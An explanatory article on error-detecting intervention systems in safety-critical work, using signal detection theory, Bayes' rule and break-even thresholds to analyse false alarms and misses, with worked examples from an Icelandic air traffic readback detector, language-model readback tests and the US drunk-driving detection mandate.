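# Acting on imperfect error detection: false alarms, misses and human authority in safety-critical work

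## What error-detecting intervention systems are

An error-detecting intervention system uses sensors, software and people to look for mistakes or dangerous conditions while work is under way and to respond when it finds one. It can warn someone, block an action or have a machine act by itself. Such systems are common in safety-critical work, where a failure can kill or injure people or seriously damage property or the environment. Some cars brake on behalf of a distracted driver. Hospital software warns a doctor about a risky prescription, air traffic control software alerts a controller to two aircraft on converging paths, and some schools use scanners and cameras to search for weapons.

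Error-detecting intervention systems are appealing because people often make mistakes. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 70 to 90% of accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, ships and nuclear power plants result directly or indirectly from human error, though such figures depend on how error is defined. Software that caught even a modest part of those errors in time would be worth having. But the software also makes mistakes, and people then have to deal with false alarms or missed errors.

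The *detector* is the part of the system that judges from data whether an error or dangerous state is present. The *intervention* is whatever happens because of that judgement.

### The chain from sensing to result

Sensors gather data, and the detector turns the data into a judgement about whether something is wrong. A person or a software rule then determines the response. The resulting intervention may avert an accident, make no difference, or sometimes cause a new accident. The steps from sensing to intervention match four functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposed these as candidates for automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing an action. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may combine a very sophisticated detector with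 an entirely manual decision.

A car's pre-crash safety system is an example of the chain. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a system that tightens the seat belt and warns the driver to brake when the car is quickly approaching the vehicle ahead. If the driver is late, the system applies the brakes. Both interventions use the same sensors, but the warning slows the car only if the driver presses the pedal, while automatic braking needs no action from the driver.

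People can also oversee a system at other stages. Engineers and managers set the rules before it runs. Someone may have to approve a decision before it takes effect, or may watch the system run and stop it if needed, or review what happened afterwards. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, treats oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect. The EDPS also warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not in itself ensure better outcomes.

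In practice, the human step may be hard to pick out. Air traffic controllers use software that predicts trajectories, flags conflicts and recommends solutions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, counts each decision to accept or override a recommendation as oversight. Controllers do this checking while they direct traffic, however heavy their workload, and not as a separate step.

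### What a detector judges

A detector may check a person's action, a machine's state or an outside situation. Gursel and colleagues describe a program that monitors nuclear plant operators during an emergency, such as a loss of coolant, and warns them when they depart from the procedure. Another searches for anomalies in the plant's systems and components. A detector in a car may register hard braking by the vehicle ahead.

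Real systems must often combine these, since few actions are wrong in themselves. A lane change is harmless on an empty road but dangerous when a faster car is coming up from behind. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) therefore separate two functions, monitoring the traffic and checking what the driver is doing. To catch a failure to brake, the computer checks the traffic first, and checks the driver only if the traffic seems unsafe. To catch a bad lane change, it checks the driver first and then the traffic. Either function can fail. If each is right in 95 of 100 cases where a driver is missing a real danger, and their failures are independent, both are right in only about 90 of those cases.

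The two driving cases also illustrate two kinds of human error, which Inagaki describes as resembling omission (leaving out an action the situation requires) and commission (taking an action that does not fit the situation). The intervention needs to start the missing action in the first case and stop the inappropriate one in the second.

Monitoring an operator raises a difficulty that monitoring a pump does not, because the operator may have the right to dismiss an alarm about themselves. The law often places that person in charge. The Convention on Road Traffic, which Inagaki quotes, requires that every driver "shall in all circumstances have his vehicle under control." Yet a driver who has missed the danger may disregard the warning for the same reason.

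A machine that overrides a person can be wrong. When a car drifts over a lane marking, the driver may be asleep, or may be steering round a child whom the sensors have not picked up. Inagaki and Sheridan ask whether a machine that detects an apparently inappropriate action should hold back on the assumption that the person has a good reason for it. The answer varies from case to case, because it depends on whether the person or the machine is more likely to be wrong at that moment, and on how much time is left.

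Error-detecting systems now monitor attention as well as actions. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built Air-Guardian, which tracks a pilot's eyes and assists when the pilot's attention wavers, according to *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*, a June 2026 MIT News notice of a Forbes article.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics and psychology that deals with picking out a signal from noise, sorts every judgement of a detector into one of four outcomes. With a forward-collision alarm as the example, they are:

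| | Error or danger present | No error or danger present |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit: the car ahead brakes hard and the alarm sounds | False alarm: the road is clear and the alarm sounds |
| **No alarm** | Miss: the car ahead brakes hard and nothing sounds | Correct silence: the road is clear and nothing sounds |

A miss can be fatal. The EDPS gives the example of a 2016 crash in which a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. False alarms can also be dangerous when the machine acts on them, because a car that brakes hard on a clear road may be hit from behind. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but calls for no response, such as a collision warning about a car that is already turning off the road. It counts as a hit in the table, even though the driver may find it as tiresome as a false alarm.

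Two rates summarise a detector's performance. The *detection rate* is the share of real errors that it flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of error-free cases that it flags. The probability that a particular alarm is right, called the *predictive value*, depends on both rates and on how common errors are.

Detectors produce all four outcomes because their evidence is ambiguous. A detector might score each case by how much it looks like an error. Error-free cases would tend to score low and real errors higher, but the scores would overlap because some error-free cases look like errors and some real errors look normal. Hanover College's teaching pages on the theory draw the two groups as curves, one for noise alone (here, error-free cases) and one for signal plus noise (real errors). The *alarm threshold* is the score at which the detector raises an alarm. Real errors that score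 below it are misses, and error-free cases that score above it are false alarms.

Moving the threshold can't reduce both misses and false alarms at once. In an invented example, the detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for error-free cases and 2 for real errors. A threshold of 1 misses about 16% of errors and gives false alarms in about 16% of error-free cases. Raising it to 2 cuts false alarms to about 2% but misses half of all errors. Lowering it to 0 cuts misses to about 2% but gives false alarms in half of error-free cases.

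Better evidence reduces both misses and false alarms because it moves the two curves further apart. If real errors averaged 3 instead of 2, a threshold halfway between the two averages would bring misses and false alarms down to about 7% each. A second sensor or a longer look at the situation might achieve that. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer that waits for more data judges the traffic more accurately, but its warning leaves the driver less time to react.

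The usual way to show all the possible settings together is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It plots the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each threshold. A very strict threshold sits near the bottom left corner, where the detector rarely sounds and so catches almost nothing. Hanover College describes a change of threshold as a movement along the curve. Loosening the threshold moves the point up and to the right, until the alarm sounds in every case at the top right corner. A detector that guessed at random would produce a straight diagonal between those corners. A better one produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner, where it would catch every error with no false alarms. The evidence fixes the curve, so an engineer who adjusts the threshold only chooses a point on it. The best point depends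 on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

### How far AI has come in detecting human error

In a 2025 paper in *Reliability Engineering & System Safety*, Gursel and colleagues reviewed 58 studies from 2013 to 2024 that apply AI to human error in safety-critical industries. Of these, 12 concern nuclear power, 11 aviation, 9 shipping and 5 medicine. The rest cover construction, railways, oil and gas and a few other fields.

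It is more informative to divide the studies by when detection happens. In 32 of the 58 studies, it happens after the error, often by sorting old accident reports, and in 12 it happens beforehand, using what-if scenarios. Only 14 cover detection during operation, when an intervention could still change the result, and 8 of those concern nuclear plants. Some of the programs in this group do something other than catch errors. One learns to run the heat-up of a reactor by itself, and another learns to fly by watching a pilot. The closest fits to an error-detecting intervention system are the nuclear procedure monitor and an assistant that gives stroke patients feedback when they make mistakes in everyday tasks.

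Performance figures in this literature need careful interpretation. In one of the studies, ChatGPT detected 95% of the diagnostic errors that the researchers gave it, but the review does not report a false-alarm rate. Without that rate, the result's horizontal position on an ROC curve is unknown.

The review repeatedly cites a shortage of data as an obstacle. Nuclear accidents are rare, so researchers train their models on simulators, which need a lot of computing and may not match a real plant. A model that works in one hospital or industry may not work in another. Many models produce output without a convincing explanation, and nuclear operators who expect to answer for the consequences may be reluctant to use them. The opposite danger is *automation bias*, where people follow a machine's output despite better evidence that it is wrong. Gursel and colleagues also list security vulnerabilities,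 poorly measured uncertainty and a lack of common testing standards, all of which make it harder to get the certification that safety-critical industries require before they deploy a model.

Their count covers only the research that their keywords found, so it is a poor guide to how many detectors are in daily use. They leave autonomous driving to a separate review, and carmakers were already fitting pre-crash braking when Inagaki wrote in 2011. Outside nuclear control rooms, though, little research had been published up to 2024 on AI that catches a person's error as it happens.

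### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually focus on whether a person is "in the loop". Human Rights Watch used this phrase, along with "on the loop" and "out of the loop", to classify robotic weapons in 2012, and all three terms have since spread to automation in general. With a human *in* the loop, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person monitors it and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

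datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data portal, gives civilian examples. An official who signs each benefit decision that the software has drafted is in the loop. An analyst who can reverse a bank's automatic block on a suspicious payment is on the loop. Software that regulates the heating of a building from sensor readings runs with people out of it. The portal adds a further role, "human in command", for those who decide what the system may do at all and can suspend it, without following individual cases. In a detection system, they are the people who would choose the alarm threshold.

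The meaning of "human in the loop" varies. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a legal scholar's talk that uses it in the strict sense of human approval. Gursel and colleagues stretch the term to cover experts who label the training data, although labelling does not involve anyone at the time of the decision. They also discuss the separate "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which a supervisor assigned to watch the automation loses track of what it is doing and intervenes late or not at all.

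The time available to intervene can change which category a person belongs in. Automatic emergency braking may let the driver override it, which formally puts the driver on the loop. But the whole event lasts a few seconds, and Inagaki considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to notice that the braking is wrong, decide to intervene and do so in that time. The driver therefore lacks final authority, which requires both the right to override the braking and a real chance to do so.

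Knowing a detector's detection rate, and that a person is involved at some point, still leaves most of the practical questions unanswered. When the alarm sounds, how likely is it that something is wrong? When does acting on it do more good than harm? What do people do after the tenth false alarm, or after months without a miss? Does a human check correct the detector's mistakes or pass them on? Should the machine warn or act, and how reliable must it be before it may act? And what does a person need, besides formal authority, to have the final say in practice?

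## Why an accurate detector can still be mostly wrong when it sounds

Most errors that safety-critical workplaces look for are rare, so a detector checks far more cases without errors than cases with them. Even if it wrongly flags only a small share of the error-free cases, it can produce more false alarms than there are real errors.

Radio calls between air traffic controllers and pilots are a well-documented example. When a controller tells a pilot to climb, turn or change speed, the pilot repeats the instruction, which controllers call a *readback*. If the pilot reads back a left turn as a right turn, the controller has to notice and correct it. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (2022), by Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues, describes software that checks readbacks automatically, with the aim of alerting the controller to errors. They developed it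 in HAAWAII, an EU-funded research project, and tested it on radio traffic from Iceland.

### From counts to Bayes' rule

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 exchanges contain a readback error, and that a detector judges 85% of exchanges correctly. If the 85% holds for exchanges with and without errors, the detector flags 17 of the 20 errors. It also flags 15% of the 980 error-free exchanges, which makes 147 false alarms. Only 17 of the 164 alarms, or about 10%, are right. In their rough version of this calculation, Helmke and colleagues assume a slightly more favourable case, in which the detector catches all 20 errors and its 150 mistakes are all false alarms. Even then, only about one alarm in eight is right.

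Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns this count into a general result. Write *b* for the base rate (how often the error occurs among all cases checked), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Hits then make up a share *d* × *b* of all cases, and false alarms make up *f* × (1 − *b*). The predictive value is the hits divided by all the alarms:

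predictive value = (*d* × *b*) / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With *b* = 0.02, *d* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.15, the formula gives 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.147), which is again about 10%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of an error in the example are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. The alarm multiplies those odds by *d*/*f*, here 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. That makes the odds 5.7 to 49, so the alarm raises the probability of an error from 2% to about 10%. For an error to be more likely than not, the alarm would have to multiply the odds by more than 49. Since the detection rate can't exceed 1, this requires a false-alarm rate below about 2%. In general, when errors are rare, an alarm is more likely right than wrong only if the false-alarm rate is below or very close to the base rate.

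An ROC curve does not show the base rate. Two workplaces can therefore run the same detector at the same point on its curve, yet most alarms may be right in one and wrong in the other.

### The Icelandic readback detector

The HAAWAII detector works in stages. Speech recognition turns the radio calls into text. A second program extracts details such as the aircraft's callsign, the type of command, its value and any conditions. This allows for differences in wording, since pilots and controllers often say the same thing differently, such as "one eight zero knots" and "one eighty" for the same speed. A set of rules then compares the instruction with the readback. Finally, a neural network trained on artificially generated errors confirms or rejects some of the alarms.

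Helmke and colleagues tested the detector on 7.7 hours of operational recordings from July to September 2020. These contained about 2,200 exchanges, of which 87 included a readback error. The detector caught 71 of the errors and raised 145 false alarms, so only 33% of its 216 alarms were right (its predictive value).

The paper gives a "false alarm rate" of 67%, meaning that 67% of the detector's alarms were false. The term usually means the share of error-free cases that are flagged, which here was only 6.9% (145 of about 2,113 exchanges). A reader who took the 67% for the usual rate would think the detector far worse than it is, and one who saw only the 6.9% might wrongly expect most of its alarms to be right.

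Overall, the detector classified 93% of exchanges correctly. A detector that never sounded would miss all 87 errors but still be more accurate, at about 96%, because it would classify the other 2,113 exchanges correctly. When errors are rare, accuracy mostly measures how a detector handles error-free cases.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as a case. Many of the 2,200 exchanges consist of a single transmission, such as a pilot's report, with no instruction to read back, so they are easy to judge correctly. If each of the 6,720 transmissions counted as a case instead, errors would make up only 1.3% of cases, and the silent detector would be almost 99% accurate. The predictive value would stay at 33% because it depends only on the alarms.

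A detector whose alarms are false two times in three can still provide useful information. The chance that an exchange contains an error is 4% overall, but 33% if the detector sounds an alarm. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.8% (16 of 1,984 exchanges).

The true detection rate could be lower than 82%. The team found candidate errors with an automatic analysis and then classified them by hand, so any error that the analysis overlooked would be missing from the total of 87. The 82% figure is also below the 90% that the paper cites for en-route airspace, where the Icelandic recordings were made. Helmke and colleagues call 82% very high because they compare it with earlier studies of airport towers and approach control, in which controllers noticed only 50 to 63% of readback errors.

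### The same detector in a staged trial

In May 2022, six Icelandic controllers took part in a two-day trial. They spoke the parts of controller and pilot, and the researchers gave them the content of the instructions and readbacks, based on real recordings. Some of the readbacks were deliberately wrong.

| | Live recordings | Staged trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | about 2,200 | 76 |
| Exchanges with an error | 87 (4%) | 51 (67%) |
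| Errors caught | 71 (82%) | 42 (82%) |
| False alarms | 145 | 6 |
| False-alarm rate | 6.9% | 24% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 67% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 93% | about 80% |

These figures come from the paper's results tables. The abstract gives slightly different ones, with 81% detection for the live recordings, and 80% detection and 11% false alarms for the trial.

The detector caught the same share of errors in both tests. It wrongly flagged a larger share of error-free readbacks in the trial (6 of 25), but its alarms were much more likely to be correct there because two thirds of the exchanges contained an error. At its trial rates, about 88% of its alarms on the live recordings would have been false, while at its live rates only about 4% of its alarms in the trial would have been.

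The 24% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 25 error-free readbacks, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 43%. The trial also used deliberately difficult examples and contained no missing readbacks, which were the most common type of error in the live recordings. The two tests therefore differ in more than their base rates, but the other differences don't explain why the alarms were more reliable in the trial, since the detector was no better at finding errors there and flagged a larger share of correct readbacks.

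### Where the false alarms came from

Helmke and colleagues also replaced parts of the software with human work to see which stage caused the false alarms. When people both transcribed the live recordings and marked up their meaning, the rules caught 84 of the 87 errors and raised only 19 false alarms. When software extracted the meaning from the human transcripts, false alarms rose to 113. Using automatic speech recognition instead of human transcripts raised them to 163. Most of the increase therefore came from extracting meaning rather than from recognizing speech.

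In one case, a controller told a pilot to climb and to cross a waypoint called RAPAX at 08:38 or later. The pilot read the instruction back correctly in slightly different words. The software failed to extract the time restriction from either transmission and treated the waypoint in the readback as a condition on the climb.

In the best of these results, people did the transcription and markup, and the rules flagged fewer than 1% of error-free exchanges. Even so, 18% of the alarms were false because errors were so rare.

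Adding the neural network as a second check cut the false alarms only from 163 to 145 and lost one hit. By itself, the network caught only 37 errors and raised 133 false alarms. It had done far better on artificially generated examples, where it detected 98% of errors and fewer than 2% of its alarms were false. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers had trained the network only on wrong readbacks and not on missing ones. Also, more than half of the generated examples contained an error, so false alarms were less likely to outnumber hits.

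### Errors that need no response

The 71 hits count as correct because each exchange broke the rules for readbacks. Helmke and colleagues point out that a broken rule is a poor guide to whether a controller would want an alarm. They distinguish errors under the rules, errors the controller should be told about, and errors the controller should raise with the pilot.

A wrong radio frequency is formally an error, but the pilot will usually correct it alone or call again. A controller may also accept a small difference in speed. But if a pilot reads back a left turn as a right turn, or gives the wrong flight level, the controller may need to act at once. About half of the 87 errors were missing readbacks, and 22% of all the errors went uncorrected. The researchers do not take this as a sign that Isavia, the Icelandic air navigation service, has a safety problem.

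An alarm about a harmless wrong frequency, or about an error the controller is already correcting, is a nuisance alarm. The HAAWAII software tracks corrections partly to avoid unnecessary alarms.

Because the 71 hits include nuisance alarms, the predictive value of 33% overstates how often an alarm deserves the controller's attention. The paper does not say how many of the hits were nuisance alarms. If half of the hits needed attention, only about one alarm in six would be useful. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because it would still flag every harmless breach of the rules. The designers would have to decide which errors should set off an alarm. Helmke and colleagues say that until someone does, nobody can know whether a 67% share of false alarms rules the system out.

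The decision about what counts as an error also changes the base rate. If only wrong turns and wrong flight levels count, errors are rarer, and every alarm about anything else is a false alarm. A detector built for a broader definition would then have a lower predictive value, even with the same software.

### Language models on constructed readbacks

Language models can handle more varied wording than fixed rules, and several teams tested them on readbacks in 2026. The models' scores are higher than the Icelandic ones in some respects, but those scores come from data in which errors are common.

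*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 readbacks based on real instructions, with 100 examples of each of ten types. Seven types contain an error, such as a wrong altitude or a missing condition. The other three are correct, although some use filler words or an unusual number format. A program that always answered "error" would therefore score 70%. Six models prompted with instructions but no examples scored only 71% to 79%. After further training on similar readbacks, three small models reached 93% to 95%.

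Suppose the best-scoring model were 94.6% accurate on faulty and correct readbacks alike, and stayed that accurate on live radio. At the Icelandic base rate of 4%, about 42% of its alarms would be right. That would be better than the 33% in Iceland, but most alarms would still be false. Chang and colleagues warn against using their test to estimate how often errors occur on live radio or to judge whether a model is ready for use. They did not test current commercial models exhaustively, for budget reasons, so stronger models may well do better.

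Their test does address nuisance alarms, because each model also has to rate how serious an error is. The researchers based the severity scheme on aviation procedures and on ratings from 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India. Given no examples, GPT-4o mini rated 46% of the readbacks as less serious than they were. The three models with further training rated severity correctly in 91 to 94% of cases. Software that could do this reliably on live traffic might stay silent about a harmless frequency error and still sound for a wrong altitude.

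Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, combined a language model with a smaller classifier and tested the system on 1,140 pairs of transmissions from Chinese air traffic. Trained controllers had transcribed the recordings, so speech recognition added no errors. The researchers created the faulty readbacks by altering correct ones. About 44% of the pairs were faulty, 48% were correct, and the rest were not readbacks. The system classified 91% of the pairs correctly, using five categories.

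One of those categories is the non-standard readback, where the pilot repeats everything correctly but not in the prescribed wording or order. For example, a pilot who had received a new radio frequency said the callsign first and added "goodbye". The system correctly labelled this as non-standard, but a controller would hardly want an alarm about it. If the software sounded an alarm for every such case, it would produce nuisance alarms even though its labels were correct.

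*Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (Chung, 2026) presents a model trained to work directly from the audio, but it shows readback checking on only two exchanges, too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. In one exchange, the readback was correct. In the other, the controller cleared an aircraft to flight level 110, the pilot read back 130, and the model's output revealed the mismatch.

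Chung measured how well the model extracted the elements that a readback checker would compare. On 56 test samples from outside the training data, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for callsigns but only 0.67 each for commands and values. On the training data, it scored at least 0.98 for all three. Chung blames much of the drop on inconsistent labels in the test data, and gives convincing examples. Even so, the model extracted every element correctly in only 21 of the 56 samples. The Icelandic results suggest that mistakes at this stage matter a great deal, since most of the false alarms there came from errors in extracting meaning.

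None of the three papers reports a predictive value on live traffic. The work from Iceland is older and uses a less sophisticated detector, but it is still the best evidence among these studies of what a controller would experience.

### Stopping drunk drivers at 99.9% accuracy

The same arithmetic applies on a much larger scale to cars that detect drunk drivers. In 2021, the US Congress told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, to require such technology in new passenger cars. The technology must work without any action by the people in the car and must prevent or limit driving when it detects impairment. The potential benefit is large, because about 30% of US road deaths in 2023, or 12,429 deaths, were in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre.

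In *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, a February 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA explained why it had not yet issued the requirement. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year. Even at 99.9% accuracy, NHTSA writes, the technology could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes a year by restricting drivers who are fit to drive or failing to stop impaired ones.

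The agency doesn't show how it calculated its range, and a simple calculation gives a higher number. If the technology judged every trip and was wrong 0.1% of the time, it would make 227 million mistakes. The agency may have assumed that only some cars would have the technology, since the requirement covers new vehicles. If a tenth of all trips were in equipped cars, there would be about 23 million mistakes, which fits the agency's range.

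A total for all mistakes also hides how they would divide between false alarms and misses. For this one needs the base rate. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involved an impaired driver. Suppose now that every car had the technology, and that it was right 99.9% of the time for impaired and unimpaired drivers alike:

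| | Impaired driver | Unimpaired driver |
|---|---|---|
| Car restricts driving | about 126.9 million | about 227 million |
| Car allows driving | about 127,000 | about 226.6 billion |

The technology would catch nearly every impaired driver, but 64% of its interventions would be false alarms. That share is close to the 67% in Iceland because, although this detector makes far fewer mistakes when nothing is wrong, the condition it looks for is also much rarer. It would raise about 1,800 false alarms for every miss. A car that never intervened would be right on 99.94% of trips, which is better than the 99.9% standard.

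These numbers are approximate because the trip and episode figures come from different years, an episode may include more than one trip, and some people counted as impaired may not exceed the legal limit. But the result does not depend on precise figures. False alarms would rise to about 78% of all alarms if the true number of impaired trips were half the estimate, and would still make up about 47% if it were double.

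The rate seems less dramatic for an individual driver. Someone who makes two trips a day, always sober, would face a wrongful restriction about once every 16 months if the mistakes were spread evenly. But for nine in ten interventions to be correct, the technology could restrict no more than about one unimpaired trip in 16,000. A standard with a single accuracy figure cannot guarantee this, so a regulator would need separate limits for false alarms and misses.

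The technology is still some way from either. NHTSA knows of no system that claims to come close to 99.9%, and considers current error rates around the legal limit unacceptably high. Breath and touch sensors that measure alcohol are still in development. Many cars already have cameras that monitor drivers, but most are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention or sudden sickness. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which campaigned for the law, is more optimistic, and states in its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2026) that passive technology against drunk driving "already exists today". The two organizations may partly be talking about different things, because a working prototype can exist long before a product accurate enough for every new car.

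The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule and allows an extension of up to three years. NHTSA published an early request for information in January 2024, which drew more than 3,000 comments. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reports that the agency had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule as of October 24, 2026.

Congress has been arguing about whether to keep the mandate. On January 22, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against cutting off money for the rule, as Hoodline (2026) reported from the congressional record. In June, however, the House Appropriations Committee approved an amendment that denies funding for the rulemaking and allows only a study, a decision that MADD (2026) condemned. In July, Representative Scott Perry was promoting a bill to repeal the mandate, according to *Joe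 Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch'* (McGreevy, 2026). The committee's vote did not change the law, so the mandate remained in place without a rule to carry it out.

### Moving a detector to a new site

A detector's predictive value depends on where it is used, so anyone who installs the detector elsewhere has to recalculate that value. For example, earlier studies cited by Helmke and colleagues found readback errors in between one in 100 and one in 16 communications. The following table uses the detection and false-alarm rates from the live Icelandic recordings and varies only the base rate.

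| Base rate | Setting | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Lowest rate in earlier studies | 11% |
| 1 in 25 | Live Icelandic recordings | 33% |
| 1 in 16 | Highest rate in earlier studies | 44% |
| 2 in 3 | Staged trial | 96% |

In practice, the other two rates would change as well. The HAAWAII team also tested its language software on radio traffic from the London approach area. Working from speech recognition output, the software correctly extracted 80% of pilots' commands in London but only 71% in Iceland, where there were more speech recognition errors and the researchers lacked flight plans that would have helped to identify the aircraft. But it also extracted slightly more commands wrongly in London (11.5% against 9.7%), so it is hard to predict which site would have had more false alarms.

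Local phrases can cause problems too. Icelandic controllers sometimes tell a pilot to change speed "on conversion", meaning when the aircraft later switches from one measure of speed to another. The software did not recognise this condition when controllers used it in the trial, so the programmers had to add it by hand.

The same detector is right more often when it is used on a population where drunk driving is more common. In the United States, many people with a conviction for drunk driving must use an ignition interlock, a device that requires a breath test before the car starts. If one in 50 of their attempted trips involved an illegal alcohol level, a device with 99.9% accuracy would be right in about 95% of its interventions, compared with 36% in the general population, as calculated above. A device can therefore work well for a high-risk group, yet most of the drivers it stops could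 be sober if every car had one. The comparison is not direct, because interlocks require a breath test and Congress wants passive technology.

A successful safety programme can also lower the base rate. If better training halved the number of readback errors in Iceland, the detector would raise about as many false alarms as before but have only half as many errors to catch. The share of correct alarms would drop from 33% to about 19%.

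Staff at a new site can measure the detector's predictive value there with fairly little work, because they only have to check the alarms. In the Icelandic recordings, that would mean reviewing 216 exchanges. Measuring the detection rate takes much more work, because the 16 errors the detector missed were among the other 1,984 exchanges.

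## When acting on an alarm does more good than harm

Whether to act on an alarm depends on its predictive value, but also on how much good a justified intervention does and how much harm an unjustified one does. If one alarm in ten is right, a nurse should probably still check the patient, but a plant operator should probably not shut down a reactor.

### The break-even probability

Write *B* for the gain from intervening when an error is present and *C* for the loss from intervening when there is none, each compared with doing nothing. If the probability of a real error is *p*, an intervention gains *p* × *B* on average and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*. It does more good than harm when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when

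*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. It is 50% if *B* and *C* are equal, and 10% if a justified intervention does nine times as much good as an unjustified one does harm.

*B* is the harm avoided by acting rather than doing nothing, so it is usually smaller than the full harm an error can do. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease causes 95 units of harm and a detected one still causes 15, because treatment is imperfect and has its own risks. A needless intervention causes 5. *B* is therefore 80, *C* is 5, and the break-even probability is about 6%. If someone would have noticed the problem anyway, *B* is smaller and the break-even probability is higher.

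The rule has a long history in medicine, where doctors often have to treat a patient before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the classic version by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Their formula, 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), is the same as the one above, with *C* replaced by *H*, the net harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease.

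Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, also considered a doctor who can order a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold and treats without testing if it is above the upper one. In between, the doctor orders the test and uses the result to decide. An operator who checks a second instrument before responding to an alarm does much the same. The check is worth making if its result could change the decision and the delay is not too dangerous.

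### Setting the alarm threshold

The break-even probability also determines where to set the alarm threshold. In terms of odds, an intervention is worthwhile when the odds of an error are better than *C* to *B*. Before the detector looks at a case, the odds are *b* to 1 − *b*, where *b* is the base rate. The detector's score then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often real errors produce that score than error-free cases do. The detector should therefore sound when the likelihood ratio exceeds

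*S* = (1 − *b*)/*b* × *C*/*B*

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. On an ROC curve, *S* is the slope at the best point. The curve is steep near the bottom left corner, where a slightly looser threshold catches many more errors for a few more false alarms, and it flattens towards the top right. Loosening the threshold does more good than harm until the slope falls to *S*. When errors are rare or false alarms do a lot of harm, *S* is large and the best threshold is strict.

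A detector that controls two interventions may therefore need two thresholds. The invented detector from the first section has scores that average 0 for error-free cases and 2 for real errors. Suppose that 4% of cases contain an error and that the detector can either turn on a light on a screen or stop a machine. Either response to a real error gains 100 units, but a needless light loses 1 unit and a needless stop loses 50.

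| | Light on a screen | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability | 1% | 33% |
| Best alarm threshold (score) | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Detection rate | 96% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 39% | 1.2% |
| Alarms that are right | 9% | 57% |

If the machine stopped every time the light came on, the needless stops would do almost five times as much harm as the justified ones did good. If the light came on only at the stricter threshold, it would miss most of the errors it could have flagged with little harm. The example assumes that someone always responds to the light in time. If people responded only half the time, the light's break-even probability would still be only about 2%.

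Early HIV tests used thresholds meant for screening donated blood. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), an article for *Scientific American*, explains that these thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although alarming a healthy person is a much worse mistake than throwing away a clean pint of blood. They also stayed the same across groups whose infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 (low-risk blood donors) to 45,000 per 100,000 (visitors to methadone clinics). With *B* and *C* held constant, that range alone would move the best slope from about 3,000 to nearly 1. More accurate confirmatory tests had since made false diagnoses rare. Swets had already argued in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (1992), using HIV testing and the detection of aircraft flaws as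 examples, that many fields overlooked the idea of adjusting a threshold to its purpose.

People who look for faults may each have a different threshold for raising an alarm. In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with electrical (eddy-current) displays. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

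### What the Icelandic alarms would have to be worth

The readback detector tested on Icelandic radio traffic produced 71 hits and 145 false alarms. If each one had led to an alert on a controller's screen, the alerts would have done more good than harm only if the benefit of a justified alert was more than about twice the harm of a false one. That seems a modest requirement if a false alert just makes the controller glance at the screen and a justified one might stop an aircraft from climbing to the wrong level.

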